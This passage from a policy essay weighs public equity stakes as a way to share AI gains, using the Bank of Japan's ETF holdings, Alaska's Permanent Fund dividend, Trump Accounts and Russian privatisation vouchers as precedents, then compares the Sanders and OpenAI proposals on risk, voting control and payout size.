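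The public has hardly noticed its profit from the ETFs, because the Bank of Japan holds on to them and pays its yearly earnings to the government. In September 2025 the Bank decided to start selling about ¥620 billion of them a year at market value. Share prices fell on the news but soon recovered most of the loss (The Japan Times, 2025). *Bank of Japan to start selling ETF holdings this month, report says* (Asia Asset Management, 2026) cites an estimate that the sale would take 112 years. In the first three months of 2026 the Bank sold holdings that had cost it ¥66 billion (Wolf Street, *Bank of Japan Accelerated QT Further, Started Selling Equity ETFs & J-REITs*, 2026).

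The Bank of Japan bought its ETF holdings over 13 years without a plan for selling them. It now plans to sell only about 0.75% of them a year, so if prices rise faster than that, its stake will grow in value while it sells. The Council on Economic Policies' *The Bank of Japan Must Define a Strategy for Its ETF Holdings* points out that the Bank will remain one of the largest owners of Japanese companies for decades and has no policy for acting as one.

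### Alaska's dividend

Alaska got its stake without buying anyone out, because the state owns the land under its largest oil field and oil companies pay it royalties. In 1976 voters changed the state constitution to put at least a quarter of these royalties into a Permanent Fund, which invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. The constitution also forbids the state to spend the fund's principal. Since 1982 nearly everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year has received an equal yearly dividend, including children and many immigrants without citizenship. The dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 per person.

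Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. The dividend had no effect on the share of people with a job, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people probably worked less because of the dividend, while the extra spending seems to have created jobs for others. Extra spending could create fewer jobs if firms met the demand with AI.

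There is little evidence on how the dividend affects prices. Consumer prices in Anchorage, Alaska's largest city, have risen more slowly than the national average since the dividend began, but falling oil prices hurt the city's housing market in the 1980s, and many goods come from other states at national prices. An effect of a few per cent on rents could easily have gone unnoticed.

Researchers disagree about how the dividend affects inequality. Berman and Reamey estimated in 2016 that 15,000 to 25,000 more Alaskans would be poor in a typical year without it, a large effect in a state of about 740,000 people. Kozminski and Baek (2017) found that larger dividends were associated with higher income inequality. Their result relies on yearly data from a single state, where the oil industry affects wages, profits and the dividend together. I would put more weight on the poverty estimate because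 it starts from what households received.

Alaska's politicians have protected the fund much better than the dividend. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. But when oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker halved the 2016 dividend to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled that legislators decide the amount each year, regardless of the formula in the law. Since 2018 the state has drawn about 5% of the fund's average value every year. That money is split between the dividend and services such as schools and police, and less than a fifth of it now goes to dividends.

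The Alaska Permanent Fund holds about $80 billion, or roughly $110,000 per resident. Its 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, though it bought less than a third as much. Under the same rules, citizens would own an AI fund, but legislators could spend its income on something other than dividends. Spending it on schools would still benefit the public, though a single adult with no children may gain little.

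### Accounts that belong to one person

Legislators would find it harder to redirect money that is already in people's own names. A person familiar with the talks told Semafor that Altman imagined a cross between Alaska's fund and Trump Accounts. The 2025 tax law created Trump Accounts and gives $1,000 to every American citizen born from 2025 to 2028 who has one. The money must go into low-fee funds that track an index of American shares. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and nobody can normally withdraw money before the year the child turns 18. After that, the rules for ordinary retirement accounts apply, including an extra 10% tax on most withdrawals before age 59½, with exceptions for expenses such as college fees.

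Every child gets the same first $1,000, but the amount families add varies. At a return of 7% a year, the $1,000 alone grows to about $3,400 by age 18, while an account whose family also adds $5,000 every year reaches about $173,000. Private donors can narrow the gap a little. Michael and Susan Dell, whose fortune comes from computers, have pledged $250 to each of 25 million children in areas that are not rich.

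Trump Accounts also buy existing shares on the market, so the government's money goes to current shareholders. With about 3.6 million births a year, the government spends roughly $3.6 billion annually, which is too little to move share prices. If AI companies donated new shares to the accounts instead, the children would gain at the expense of the companies' existing owners.

### Selling early

If everyone gets shares, the poor may soon sell them to the rich. Russia is the best-known example. In 1992 the government gave every citizen a voucher that could be exchanged for shares in state companies. Inflation was destroying people's savings, few people knew what the companies were worth, and many sold their vouchers for cash. The vouchers traded for between about $4 and $20, and a small group of buyers collected large stakes. Americans have better information and stable money, but many also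 cash out. Wang, Zhai and Lynch followed about 160,000 workers who left jobs with a retirement plan. On leaving, 41% cashed out savings, and most of those withdrew the whole account, although they usually had to pay income tax and a 10% penalty for early withdrawal.

Selling shares is often sensible. Someone with $1,000 in locked shares and $1,000 of credit card debt earns perhaps $70 a year on the shares and pays about $210 on the debt. Selling the shares to repay the debt would leave her about $140 a year better off. A limit on sales therefore hurts people in the worst financial position most, while families that would have kept their shares anyway lose nothing.

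The danger of concentrated ownership, Trammell and Ho's second reason for giving capital, is a better argument for limits on sales than the claim that poor people save badly. Each person may be better off selling, yet a few buyers could end up controlling the companies. Preventing that would benefit everyone but burden poor holders, so it would be fair to pay them something.

In 1998 the Hong Kong government bought HK$118 billion of local shares to stop a market panic. From 1999 it sold them to the public through an investment fund, with a small discount for ordinary residents and free extra units for small investors who held on for one or two years. Nobody had to keep their units, but the offer only reached people who could afford to buy them.

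Locked accounts can also go unclaimed. Britain's Child Trust Funds, which the government opened for children born between 2002 and 2011, did not normally allow early withdrawals. In 2024 more than 670,000 young adults had not claimed their accounts, which were worth about £2,200 on average.

A fund like Alaska's avoids most of these problems. Residents can't sell their part of it, and they can spend the dividend as they like. Altman's 2021 plan also barred people from selling or borrowing against future payments, but it let them sell the shares they had already received. Over time those shares could end up with the owners who had paid the tax.

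### Too many eggs, and other people's eggs

Futurism objects that OpenAI's fund would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. The risk depends on what the fund holds. Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies, while OpenAI's would also hold the firms that use AI. A fund of only AI shares insures people against falling wages in the same way as a dividend linked to AI revenue. But if competition passes the gains from AI to customers, that fund could fall in value while people lose work. A broader fund would protect people better in that case.

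AI would also affect people who have no share in the fund. OpenAI proposes a fund for "every citizen", and the government's $1,000 for Trump Accounts goes only to children who are citizens. A non-citizen in Ohio who loses her job to AI would have no stake in OpenAI's fund, and neither would a call-centre worker in Manila whose employer's payments for AI raise the profits of American companies. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's paper is mostly about the United States, although the paper says the solutions must be global. Other governments cannot easily make American companies pay tax in shares, but they can buy shares at the market price, as Norway does, or tax AI companies' sales in their countries.

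The sharpest disagreement is over who votes the shares. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate would vote half of the shares in the largest AI companies and block decisions it thought harmful. Supporters see this control as the main purpose of the plan. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, called the bill a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

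Even a small stake gives a government a financial reason to be gentle with AI companies, and a company can offer shares to get gentler treatment. OpenAI's 5% offer became public days after Washington had delayed its GPT-5.6 model, according to Tom's Hardware. Norway limits this conflict of interest by investing its fund abroad and holding at most 10% of a company's shares. An American AI fund could not invest only abroad, since most of the leading companies are American. It could hold non-voting shares, but that would give up the control that Trammell and Ho value.

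### Income this year

Ownership stakes are slow to produce cash. Sanders's fund would owe about $350 billion a year if it paid out 5% of its value, but large American technology companies pay well under 1% of their value in dividends, and OpenAI pays none. The fund would have to sell about 4% of its shares every year to cover the difference. Unless dividends rose, the public's stake in the companies would fall from 50% to 25% in 17 years, and the buyers would mostly be people with savings. The fund could still grow in value if share prices rose quickly enough.

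A smaller stake would pay people very little. The essay *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that the offer either rests on hype or falls far short of the damage, and the figures support the second claim. If a 50% stake in the AI companies is worth $7 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $0.7 trillion. At a 5% annual payout, it would pay $35 billion a year, or about $100 per person. That is about a quarter of 1% of American wages, which total roughly $13 trillion a year. To pay each adult $10,000 a year at the same rate, a fund would need $54 trillion, more than four-fifths of the value of all the shares and mutual funds that American households own.

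Tom's Hardware reports that Vice President Vance said Trump preferred equity to cash payouts, but by September Trump was promising $5,000 cheques. Cheques suit people who have already lost their jobs, because ownership stakes can take years to pay out. Alaska paid its first dividend six years after creating its fund, and a child born in 2026 cannot normally withdraw money from a Trump Account until 2044. Taxes or permits on AI could pay for cheques while a fund grows.
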